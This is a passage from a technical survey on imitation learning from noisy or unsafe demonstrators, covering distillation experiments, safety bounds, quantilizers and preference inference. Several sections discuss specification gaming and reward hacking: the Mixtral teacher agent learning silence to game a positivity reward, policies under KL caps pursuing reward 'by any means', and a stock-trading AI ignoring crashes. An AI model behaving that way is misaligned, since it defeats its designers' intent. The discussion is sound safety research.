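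The first test was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The clean teacher was a small model with near-perfect accuracy. To create the noisy teacher, the researchers randomly replaced each digit with probability η = 0.2 and made every digit after the first error random. About 0.3% of the noisy teacher's solutions, or roughly 9,000 out of 3 million, were free of errors.

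With η = 0, most methods learned the task and cloning learned it fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. With η = 0.2, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, but cloning and both standard forms of distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

The failure of standard distillation is more surprising, since it also uses the teacher's advice on states the student reaches. Random sampling leads an untrained student into errors, and in this test the teacher's advice was worthless after any error. Choosing the most probable token keeps the student free of errors for longer. In further tests, a little randomness did no harm, but a lot made both versions of NAIL perform worse. The noise was deliberately close to the worst case for cloning, because an error destroyed all the information in the rest of the solution. With shorter sums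 and milder noise, cloning sometimes did better than with a clean teacher, perhaps because the errors exposed the student to a wider range of situations.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. Before training, the student solved 9.09% of the problems. The teacher solved 59.89% at a sampling temperature of 1 but none at a temperature of 4, where its answers often broke down into random characters.

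With the teacher at temperature 1, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning, and the two forward forms reached about 40%. Noise may not be the reason for this gap, because a student this small probably cannot match its teacher exactly, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumes that it can. At temperature 4, cloning and both standard forms of distillation ended at 0%, so the student lost the little ability it had before training. In their main discussion, Sriraman and colleagues describe the reverse version of NAIL as the only method that remained effective, but in their appendix they report that both versions improved on the untrained student.

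A student can learn even from a teacher that never gets an answer right, because raising the temperature makes the teacher choose its preferred token less often without changing which token it prefers. Over a whole solution, the errors lead to a wrong answer, but the teacher still tends to favor the right token at each step. This noise differs from the noise in the theorems, however, because its strength varies from token to token.

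### When the student's states make the advice worse

The theory assumes that the noise rate is the same in every state. But several studies from 2026 suggest that a real teacher can give worse advice about a half-finished answer that it would never have written itself.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared standard distillation with a simpler method in which the student writes all its answers once, before training begins. The simpler method did better for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs. For one small Qwen3 student, it raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 9.0% to 39.8%, compared with 26.2% under standard distillation. The advantage tended to be largest when teacher and student initially disagreed most about which tokens were likely. For such pairs, the student's answers grew longer during standard training and moved further from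 anything the teacher would produce. Training on the student's original answers also beat training on the teacher's answers in both pairs where the two were compared, so the study does not favour a return to cloning. The student's own states seem to be useful, but continually refreshing them with new answers can do harm.

*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related danger in training a student only on problems it often gets wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations the researchers counted, even as the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. They suggest that a teacher given a solution with a mistake in it may continue the mistake. The sizes of the falls mean little, because the main test had only 30 problems and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when the test was repeated. A general software fault is unlikely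 to explain the falls, since the same training code raised a weaker student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems.

A more capable teacher does not necessarily solve the problem. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a large gap between teacher and student can turn the teacher's signal into counterproductive noise. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student on text generated by a blend of the two models, which keeps it closer to states where the teacher's advice is reliable. The student should still generate most of the training text, but the teacher's advice helps little once the student has strayed far from those states.

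### Safety of the copy and of the training

Sriraman and colleagues' guarantees concern total reward and include no cost thresholds, but they also imply a bound on expected cost if the clean expert is deterministic. In that case, the learner departs from the clean expert in at most a share 4Δ of runs and behaves identically in the rest. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and C, the learner's expected cost is therefore at most 4CΔ above the clean expert's. With Δ = 0.001 and C = 10, the excess is at most 0.04. The learner is then safe if the clean expert's expected cost is at least 0.04 below the threshold, but may not be if that cost is exactly at the threshold. Copying a clean expert who intends to break the limit gives no protection.

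The same numbers are less reassuring for a hard constraint, such as never hitting a pedestrian. Up to 0.4% of runs may depart from the clean expert's behaviour, and the theorem does not rule out collisions in those runs.

These limits apply to the finished policy. During training, the learner must follow its own policy in every round, and NAIL's first round uses an equal mixture of all the candidates, good and bad. When a student model is writing solutions to mathematics problems, a bad round produces a wrong answer that nobody uses, but a car in a bad round drives badly. The demonstrator's advice does not prevent this because the car does not follow it. If the early policies crash in 1% of runs, a thousand rounds will cause about ten crashes.

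A simulator avoids the danger if it is realistic enough and the demonstrator can answer questions about it. On a real road, a supervisor could take the wheel before each crash. But if the supervisor is the same noisy demonstrator, their driving errors again affect which states the learner sees, and each intervention reduces the advantage of asking questions.

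## When demonstrators themselves break the constraints

Most of the guarantees so far allow demonstrators to be slow or clumsy, as long as they never exceed a safety threshold. Recordings of ordinary behaviour often fail that condition, as the number of speeding drivers in Britain suggests. How much harm an unsafe demonstration does depends on how the learner uses it. A learner that copies everyone equally picks up a little of the bad behaviour, but one that searches the demonstrations for the behaviour with the highest reward may pick up almost only the bad behaviour.

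### One bad corner

CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, certifies every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations because every demonstrator meets every threshold. Suppose instead that demonstrator i exceeds the threshold ξ on some cost by vᵢ, with vᵢ = 0 for a demonstrator who stays within it. If a policy π in the hull has weights λ₁, …, λₖ, the last step of the safety proof becomes:

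J(π) ≤ ξ + λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ ≤ ξ + the largest vᵢ

The policy therefore exceeds the threshold by at most the weighted average of the demonstrators' excesses. In the speed example, where the limit is 1, suppose one driver in 200 travels at 1.3 and the rest obey the limit. If all drivers are weighted equally, the mixture exceeds the limit by at most 0.0015.

With a linear reward, an optimiser matches the demonstrator who does best at the new task instead of weighting all demonstrators equally. A new fast driver therefore drives at a speed of 1.3, the full violation, while a new slow driver is unaffected. Since breaking a limit often increases the reward, unsafe demonstrators tend to be at the corners that an optimiser selects.

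Adding demonstrators raises the probability that at least one of them is unsafe. If each has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, that probability is 1 − 0.99ᵏ for k demonstrators, which is 18% for 20, 87% for 200 and over 99.99% for 1,000.

The size of the violation can also grow with the number of demonstrators. Suppose fast drivers' average speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. The fastest of 10 drivers then travels at 1.03 on average, the fastest of 100 at 1.08 and the fastest of 1,000 at 1.11. Extra demonstrators brought the learner closer to the best legal speed when noise never took a driver over the limit, but here the same search takes it past that speed, and the learner observes only a higher return.

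Given an upper limit m on the number of unsafe demonstrators, a learner can still certify safe policies, although Lindner and colleagues' paper does not include this method. The learner certifies a policy only if it stays in the hull of the remaining demonstrations whichever m demonstrators are left out. At least one of these choices leaves out all the unsafe demonstrators, so every certified policy is safe. If each of 200 demonstrators has a 1% chance of being unsafe, there is a 98% chance that m = 5 is large enough.

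The drawback is a smaller safe set. It loses any corner that only a few people demonstrated, even if all of them were safe. With d features, the set is guaranteed to be non-empty only if k is greater than m(d + 1), so with 20 features the unsafe share, m/k, must be below about 4.8%. In one dimension, the method drops the m fastest and the m slowest drivers. If 43% of drivers speed, it keeps only the speeds between the 43rd and 57th percentiles. The top of that range is about right, but the slow speeds are excluded unnecessarily because the method has no information about which direction is dangerous.

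### Why a cautious demonstrator is safer to copy

Demonstrators who are all safe can still produce an unsafe copy. If a limit stops demonstrators from earning more reward, an exactly optimal demonstrator usually operates at that limit, with no room for error. With a speed limit of 1.0, a copying error of +0.05 turns an optimal demonstrator's speed of 1.0 into an illegal 1.05, but turns a cautious demonstrator's 0.9 into 0.95, which is still legal. The table assumes that copying errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05.

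| Demonstrator's speed | Reward the demonstrator loses | Chance that the copy exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.1% |

A demonstrator's value gap is a drawback when the aim is low regret, but it improves safety only if it comes from keeping a margin inside the constraints. A driver who takes a needlessly long route at exactly the speed limit has a value gap but no margin. Even when a group of cautious drivers provides a margin, an optimiser can use it up by choosing the fastest of them.

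A racing experiment by Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, supports the same conclusion. Their expert, a controller that drives a simulated car around an L-shaped track, broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 runs by straying too far from the centreline or turning more than 90 degrees off course. They then added a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest action it can certify as safe. The filtered expert had no violations, but policies trained to copy it did in 24 of 360 runs (6.7%). The filter changes an action only as much as necessary, which probably leaves little room for copying errors.

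### How much cost a copy can add

The limit on a copy's extra cost in the previous section covered only deterministic clean experts. A similar limit holds for any demonstrator if the total cost of a run lies between 0 and C. Let D be the total variation distance between the copy's runs and the demonstrator's, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. Then:

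J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + C × D

D describes whole runs, whereas training usually compares single actions. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a bound on lost reward that starts from single actions, and the same argument works for cost:

J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + (2A/(1−γ)) × √K

A is the most that a single action can change the copy's expected future cost. K is the largest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the copy's action probabilities from the demonstrator's in any state. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree. With A = 1, γ = 0.9 and K = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most 0.2. To reduce this bound to 0.02, K must be a hundred times smaller.

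The theorem's weak point is that it relies on the divergence over all states, and recordings cannot show how well the copy agrees with the demonstrator in states the demonstrator never visited. Burnwal and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the average divergence over recorded states. A learner can estimate this average, but the theorem no longer applies.

In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out that even a perfect copy of the demonstrator can produce different results in the same environment, because of disturbances and errors in the training model. They combine an imitation method that limits the effect of copying errors with a controller that counteracts disturbances. Their design needs a nominal model of how the system moves, and it preserves the demonstrator's behaviour even if that behaviour was unsafe.

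### Asking when unsure

A learner doesn't have to guess in unfamiliar states if it can hand control back to the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a cautious imitator that does this. It starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. The list can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered.

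At each step, the imitator ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it. These probabilities often add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if two candidates remain at a junction, one might brake with probability 70% and the other with probability 50%, and each otherwise continues. The imitator then brakes with probability 50%, continues with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%.

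If the demonstrator's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability by its own choice than the demonstrator would. Adding the steps where the demonstrator takes over gives:

P(action) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(action under the demonstrator)

The cautious imitator assigns probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, even in a situation nobody has seen before. This protection also covers training. The interactive methods of Sriraman and colleagues must act on their own early policies, but the cautious imitator hands over control while it is uncertain, so it doesn't need an environment that resets after each crash.

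Three of the paper's theorems make this precise. Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true policy from its shortlist is at most α/w. The expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's lifetime is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, so questions become rare, though they may never stop. An event that is improbable enough when the demonstrator acts is also improbable when the imitator acts, provided the environment and the demonstrator react to an action the same way whoever chose it.

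Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

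The theorems are much less informative about this example than the simulation. If the candidates start with equal weights, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum could not have exceeded 32,768. The bound on improbable events is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). In practice, the firm guarantee covers only things the demonstrator would never do, but a demonstrator who makes random errors may have a small chance of doing almost anything.

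The method needs a demonstrator who is always available, a list of candidates that includes the demonstrator's exact policy, and an α well below that policy's unknown prior weight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that including the exact policy is unrealistic in many settings. The demonstrator must also be safe, because an imitator that asks a habitual speeder what to do at a junction can get unsafe advice.

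### Quantilizers

A cautious imitator does not try to do better than its demonstrator, whereas CoCoRL's optimiser picks the best corner, which may be unsafe. Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an AI system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

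A quantilizer ranks the demonstrators' behaviour by the stated reward, keeps the top share q and picks from it at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrators behave that way. At q = 1 it copies them, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best thing any of them does. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates the central property, which is that no behaviour becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that:

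expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the demonstrators

Suppose that two of 200 drivers travel at 1.3 and the others at 1 or less, and that the reward is speed.

| Share kept (q) | Drivers to choose from | Trips above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 1% |
| 10% | 20 | 10% |
| 1% | 2 | 100% |

The bound is exact in this case. A small q earns more but concentrates the choice on the speeders.

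Taylor's main theorem covers a reward that leaves something out. Suppose the omission can only make true performance worse than the stated reward suggests, and by at most k on average for the demonstrators. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average stated reward minus k/q, and some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. The post *when to use quantilization* justifies the assumption about k on the grounds that teachers may forget to include some failures in the reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the reward omits the speed limit and most demonstrators speed, k is large and the guarantee is weak.

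The guarantee also depends on whether the stated reward omits harms, benefits or both. Carey shows that only pure copying has a guarantee if the stated reward can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms. A few excellent runs may offset many bad ones in the demonstrators' average, and a quantilizer that ranks runs by the stated reward may discard the excellent ones.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a standard reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat standard agents on all three tasks. Compared with simple copying, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including video pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms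 the baselines is therefore too strong. Quantilizers may have done worse than copying on those two tasks because keeping only the top few per cent of the data leaves little for training.

The factor 1/q applies to a single choice, such as which policy to follow for a whole run. If a learner makes a new choice at each step, the factors can multiply. With q = 0.5, ten such choices could make a sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely.

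### When the learner has only an imitation to go by

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a similar safeguard, which is to penalise or cap the new policy's KL divergence from a base model trained to predict human text. Conditioning on an event with probability p produces a divergence of log(1/p), so a cap at least that large lets the policy make the event certain. Suppose the demonstrators break a rule in 1% of runs and the base model copies them perfectly. A cap of about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) then allows a policy that breaks the rule in every run. By comparison, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats and would break the rule in at most 10% of runs.

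Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a cap can fail even if the demonstrators never break the rule. The base model only imitates the demonstrators, and a careful imitator is uncertain about what they would do in situations it has not seen. It therefore gives some probability to actions they would never take, and reinforcement learning can select for those actions.

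Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more weight. For any event that has never happened, such as the first snowfall, each candidate policy has a twin that behaves identically until it snows and then pursues the highest reward by any means. If describing the twin takes Δ extra bits, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before the snowfall can't distinguish the two, so this ratio never falls, however many recordings the imitator has. After the snowfall, a policy can switch to the twin's behaviour with a one-time increase in divergence of about Δ bits.

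The theorem does not show that every cap is too loose. If the twin's extra instructions took 500 bits, the switch would require a divergence of about 350 nats, far above a cap of 10 or 20. But the divergence in the theorem is a total over the system's whole life, so a policy allowed 10 nats in each conversation could accumulate 350 after 35 conversations.

Another objection is that no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that if such a careful reasoner fails, anyone whose systems are becoming more careful should worry. They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a cap of 20 nats for the whole chat, it learned to say nothing, because the student then sent empty replies, which reliably scored 0.5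 out of 1. With a cap of 10 nats, it partly learned the same behaviour.

Under a cap of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 chats. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly stays silent in even that share of real conversations. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's chats above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons. Most of the agent's divergence from the base model came early, when it switched to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little. The experiment shows how a capped policy can amplify simple behaviour that the demonstrators would rarely show. It does not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions.

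The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true policy stays on its shortlist, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any cap on divergence from the imitator also caps divergence from the demonstrator. The cap then rules out any action the demonstrator would never take. When no policy meets the cap, the system has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea because they had no practical way to approximate the cautious imitator. Even with a perfect cautious imitator, if demonstrators break a rule in 1% of runs, a policy would still need only 4.6 nats of divergence to break it every time.

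### Learning from labelled bad examples

None of these safeguards can separate bad habits from good ones, because the recordings don't show which are which. Burnwal and colleagues supply that information with a small set of trajectories labelled as unsafe, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. The learner also gets a large unlabelled set in which the drivers perform well but vary in how safe they are. It does not see any rewards or costs.

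The OSIL algorithm first trains a cost model that scores each action in each state from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total score of a labelled trajectory above that of an unlabelled one. OSIL then trains a policy to copy the unlabelled trajectories while avoiding actions that lead to high predicted costs. The weight on safety rises when the policy's predicted cost is higher than the data's and falls when it is lower.

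In six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with obstacles or hazards, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative. Its safety was comparable to that of a method trained with the true rewards and costs. Simple copying earned high rewards but also incurred high costs. On one navigation task, performance declined gradually as the researchers reduced the number of labelled trajectories from 50 to 5.

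These results come without a safety guarantee. The paper's theorem limits only lost reward, and the final training objective contains no safety threshold, so the policy learns to be safer than the data but not how safe it must be. In the speed example, a label on a driver at 1.3 shows that high speeds are bad but not whether 1.1 is legal. The method also relies on the unlabelled trajectories being safer on average than the labelled ones. At a stop sign where hardly anyone stops, unlabelled trajectories would be about as bad as labelled ones, and the learner would gain very little from comparing them.

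### Training towards a known safe set

Cao and Borrelli's method needs no labelled examples, but it does need a safety filter, which requires someone to already know the limits and how the car moves. Training alternates between a step that moves the policy towards the demonstrator's actions and a block of safety steps that move the policy's own actions towards the nearest ones the filter accepts. After training, the policy drives without the filter.

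The more common approach adds a penalty for unsafe actions to the copying objective, which leaves a compromise between the two. Suppose the demonstrator travels at 1.3, the limit is 1, and the learner minimises:

½(x − 1.3)² + (λ/2)(x − 1)²  for speeds x above 1

The minimum is at x = 1 + 0.3/(1 + λ). This is 1.03 for λ = 10 and above the limit for every finite λ. With enough safety steps, the alternating method can get as close to 1 as the user wants.

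The table gives the racing results. Each learned policy drove without the filter.

| Driver | Runs with a violation | Average lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 |
| Copy of the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 |
| Copy of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Copy trained with a penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Alternating method | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

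The alternating method cut violations from 15% to 1% without slowing the car, but it needed more computation during training. Five of its seven violations came from one of the six training runs, so a single run could be noticeably worse than the average.

Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the policy's actions become safe in every training state. The conditions require each safety step to change mainly the actions that need correcting. These conditions did not hold in the racing task, where the filter had to correct the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states and most of each block's effect was on actions that were already safe.

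The improvement seems to have come from the data, which the researchers collected with DAgger. Safety steps early in training led the car into safer states, so it collected safer examples to copy. When the researchers trained new policies by simple copying, 13 of 360 runs had violations with data from an alternating training run, compared with 110 with data from an ordinary one. The researchers still recommend keeping a filter as a fallback, because the theorem covers only training states, and in this task it doesn't cover even those.

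In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) object that safe imitation methods usually depend on this kind of information, such as hand-written constraints or a simulator, which a robot in someone's home may not have. Their method uses only the demonstrations and the policy's own vision system. It finds the region where the robot can see and recognise its goal, and steers the robot back if it is about to leave that region. On a real robot arm, this raised one policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%.

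However, they guarantee that the policy succeeds as often as it can from inside that region. A robot that copied a careless demonstrator could stay in the region, complete every task and still spill hot water.

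## When the assumed kind of error is wrong

Most guarantees that tolerate imperfect demonstrators rely on a description of the demonstrators' errors, such as a value gap, a value of β or a noise rate. That description can have the wrong number, or it can describe the wrong kind of error. People often make the second mistake by treating a demonstrator's habit as random noise.

### Noise averages out and habits do not

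In the speed example the limit is 1. Suppose a learner knows that drivers like speed and never break the limit. It assumes Boltzmann noise over policies with β = 50, so it expects drivers to average 2% below the limit. If the assumption is right, the learner can soon work out the limit from recordings. The most likely limit is the speed of the fastest driver, and the fastest of 100 drivers is on average only 0.0002 below 1.

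Suppose that every driver keeps to 0.8 out of habit. Under the learner's model, a speed of 0.8 is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely if the limit is 0.8 than if it is 1. The speeds of ten such drivers are more than 10⁴³ times more likely under the wrong limit than under the right one. Letting the learner estimate β from the recordings makes this worse, because the speeds hardly vary and the learner infers that the drivers are extremely skilled.

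The same thing happens whenever a learner averages over demonstrators. If their errors have mean b and standard deviation σ, the average of n independent demonstrators has an expected squared error of:

b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, going from one demonstrator to a hundred reduces the second term from 0.0025 to 0.000025 but leaves the first at 0.04, so more data narrows the learner's confidence interval around the wrong answer.

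Here the mistake slows a new fast driver by 0.2 and endangers nobody. If the drivers habitually traveled at 1.2, the same learner would set the limit at 1.2.

A better noise model can account for one person's habits, as with Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter who keeps taking the longer route. They tested noise over policies on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their model adapted to a player within a game of less than three minutes. It predicted people's actions far better than trajectory noise did, and about as well as a cloned policy trained on much more human data. However, the model must be given the reward, and it assumes that people are usually close to optimal.

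When a learner infers a speed limit from ten trips that one driver made at 0.8, assuming trajectory noise makes the trips count as ten separate pieces of evidence, which favour the wrong limit by a factor of 10⁴³. Assuming noise over policies makes them count as one, which reduces the factor to 22,000. But ten different drivers still count as ten independent draws, so a habit they all share misleads the learner as badly as it would under trajectory noise.

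### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

Knowing that 0.8 is a habit would help a learner, but it cannot discover this from the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even a learner that knows the policy π perfectly cannot, from this alone, rule out any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

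Every reward R passes this test, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. The learner therefore cannot rule out any goal. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the learner does, its regret under some possible goal is at least half of the worst possible. For example, suppose speeds run from 0 to 1 and a passenger values speed x at either x or −x. The safest choice is 0.5, which has a regret of 0.5 in both cases, half the worst possible regret of 1.

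Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Three absurd explanations of the driver at 0.8 are then among the simplest:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner always produces a speed of 0.8.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for travelling at 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
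- The driver gets a reward of −1 for travelling at 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares program lengths. Any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour also describes it, because running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to that description, so its length is within a small constant of the minimum.

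A similar argument applies to a sensible explanation and its opposite. A person who pursues R with planner p behaves identically to one who wants −R and gets everything backwards, and the second description is only slightly longer. If it is 20 bits longer, a prior based on program length favours one over the other by at most a factor of about a million, and no amount of data can change that factor.

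A critic can question the argument's premises that any function counts as a planner and that operations such as "pick the largest" are short in the chosen programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, supporting this with examples instead of a proof. One example is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect what people will pay. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. If human behaviour does come from a compact goal and a compact planner, that pair is still only about as simple as the absurd ones.

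The argument also applies to constraints. If a demonstrator's planner produces 0.8 regardless of the law, its behaviour is consistent with a legal limit of 0.5, a limit of 1 or no limit. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that a demonstrator is safe. Mixtures of safe demonstrations can be proved safe without separating goals from biases, but the proof assumes that the demonstrations are safe, so someone has to vouch for the demonstrators.

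Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that learners need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly judge each other's aims and errors, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

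One such assumption is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It is not enough by itself, because it does not rule out a person who wants −R but plans to minimize it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two additional assumptions separately. Under the first, the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks, learns how the demonstrator plans from those, and uses this to infer the reward in other tasks. Under the second, the learner knows no rewards but starts with a model of a nearly optimal planner, then adjusts that model and the inferred rewards together.

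The experiment used 12 simulated demonstrators in gridworlds. Six were noise-free: one was optimal, and the others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were the same demonstrators with Boltzmann noise added. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version 7,000 of them came with known rewards. The table shows what share of the highest possible reward a planner earned by pursuing the reward the learner had inferred.

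| Learner's approach | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Demonstrator with only Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn it starting from near-optimality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Assume optimality, with an exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

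When the learner started from a random planner instead of a nearly optimal one, the average fell to 2.6%, as expected from the impossibility argument.

The first four rows use a neural network that only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from this approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for the six noise-free demonstrators, where the exact planner always beat the planner learned from known rewards. But the exact planner did worse in five of the six noisy cases, often by a wide margin. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

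A learner may not need to model the demonstrator's bias exactly. In *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming Boltzmann noise when the demonstrator had a different bias greatly harmed inference, both in random decision problems and in a driving simulation. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. For a short-sighted demonstrator, even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness worked better.

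### Recovering an intention from unknown noise

A milder version of the problem arises when errors affect only some steps. Suppose a demonstrator turns left at a junction 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. They may intend to turn left, with noise sending them right 40% of the time, or intend to turn right, with noise sending them left 60% of the time. This ambiguity is why Sriraman and colleagues need extra assumptions to recover even a deterministic clean expert when the noise is unknown.

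Their algorithm NAILGUN relies on upper bounds, α on the noise rate and ρ on the share of the noise that falls on any one action, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. If the noise rate at the junction is at most 40%, the intention must be to turn left. The number of rounds of questions that the guarantee requires is proportional to:

1 / (1 − α(1 + ρ))²

If all the noise can fall on one wrong action (ρ = 1), this factor is 25 for α = 0.4 and 2,500 for α = 0.49. If no wrong action gets more than a tenth of the noise (ρ = 0.1), the factor for α = 0.49 is only 4.7. Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid the steep rise as α(1 + ρ) approaches 1.

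These conditions assume that the demonstrator has no habitual errors. A driver who means to stop at a certain sign but never does has a noise rate of 100% there and makes the same error every time, so asking for another demonstration gives the same wrong action.

### How far a small modelling error can lead

Human behaviour will never match a simple model exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. They assume unlimited data and ask whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are weakly equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

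| Learner's model | Errors it tolerates while finding the same optimal policies | Errors it tolerates while finding the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | Fails even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann noise over actions | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

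The strong sense matters more when there are constraints. Suppose a driver values routes A, B and C in that order, but takes them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time because C is familiar. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will correctly infer that A is best, but will rank C above B. If a safety rule then closes A, the learner will choose C instead of B.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how wrong the inferred reward can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does under Boltzmann noise, two rewards with a distance close to 1 can still produce almost identical policies. An arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can therefore lead to inferring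 a nearly opposite reward.

For example, suppose a driver with β = 1 prefers route A to route B by 0.001. The driver chooses A 50.025% of the time. A driver with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time, and a learner would need about 16 million trips to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true figure is above or below 50%. The distance between the two drivers' rewards is 1, but either driver loses only 0.001 of reward per trip by taking the wrong route. The measure is designed to ignore the size of rewards, so some harmless mistakes count as total failures.

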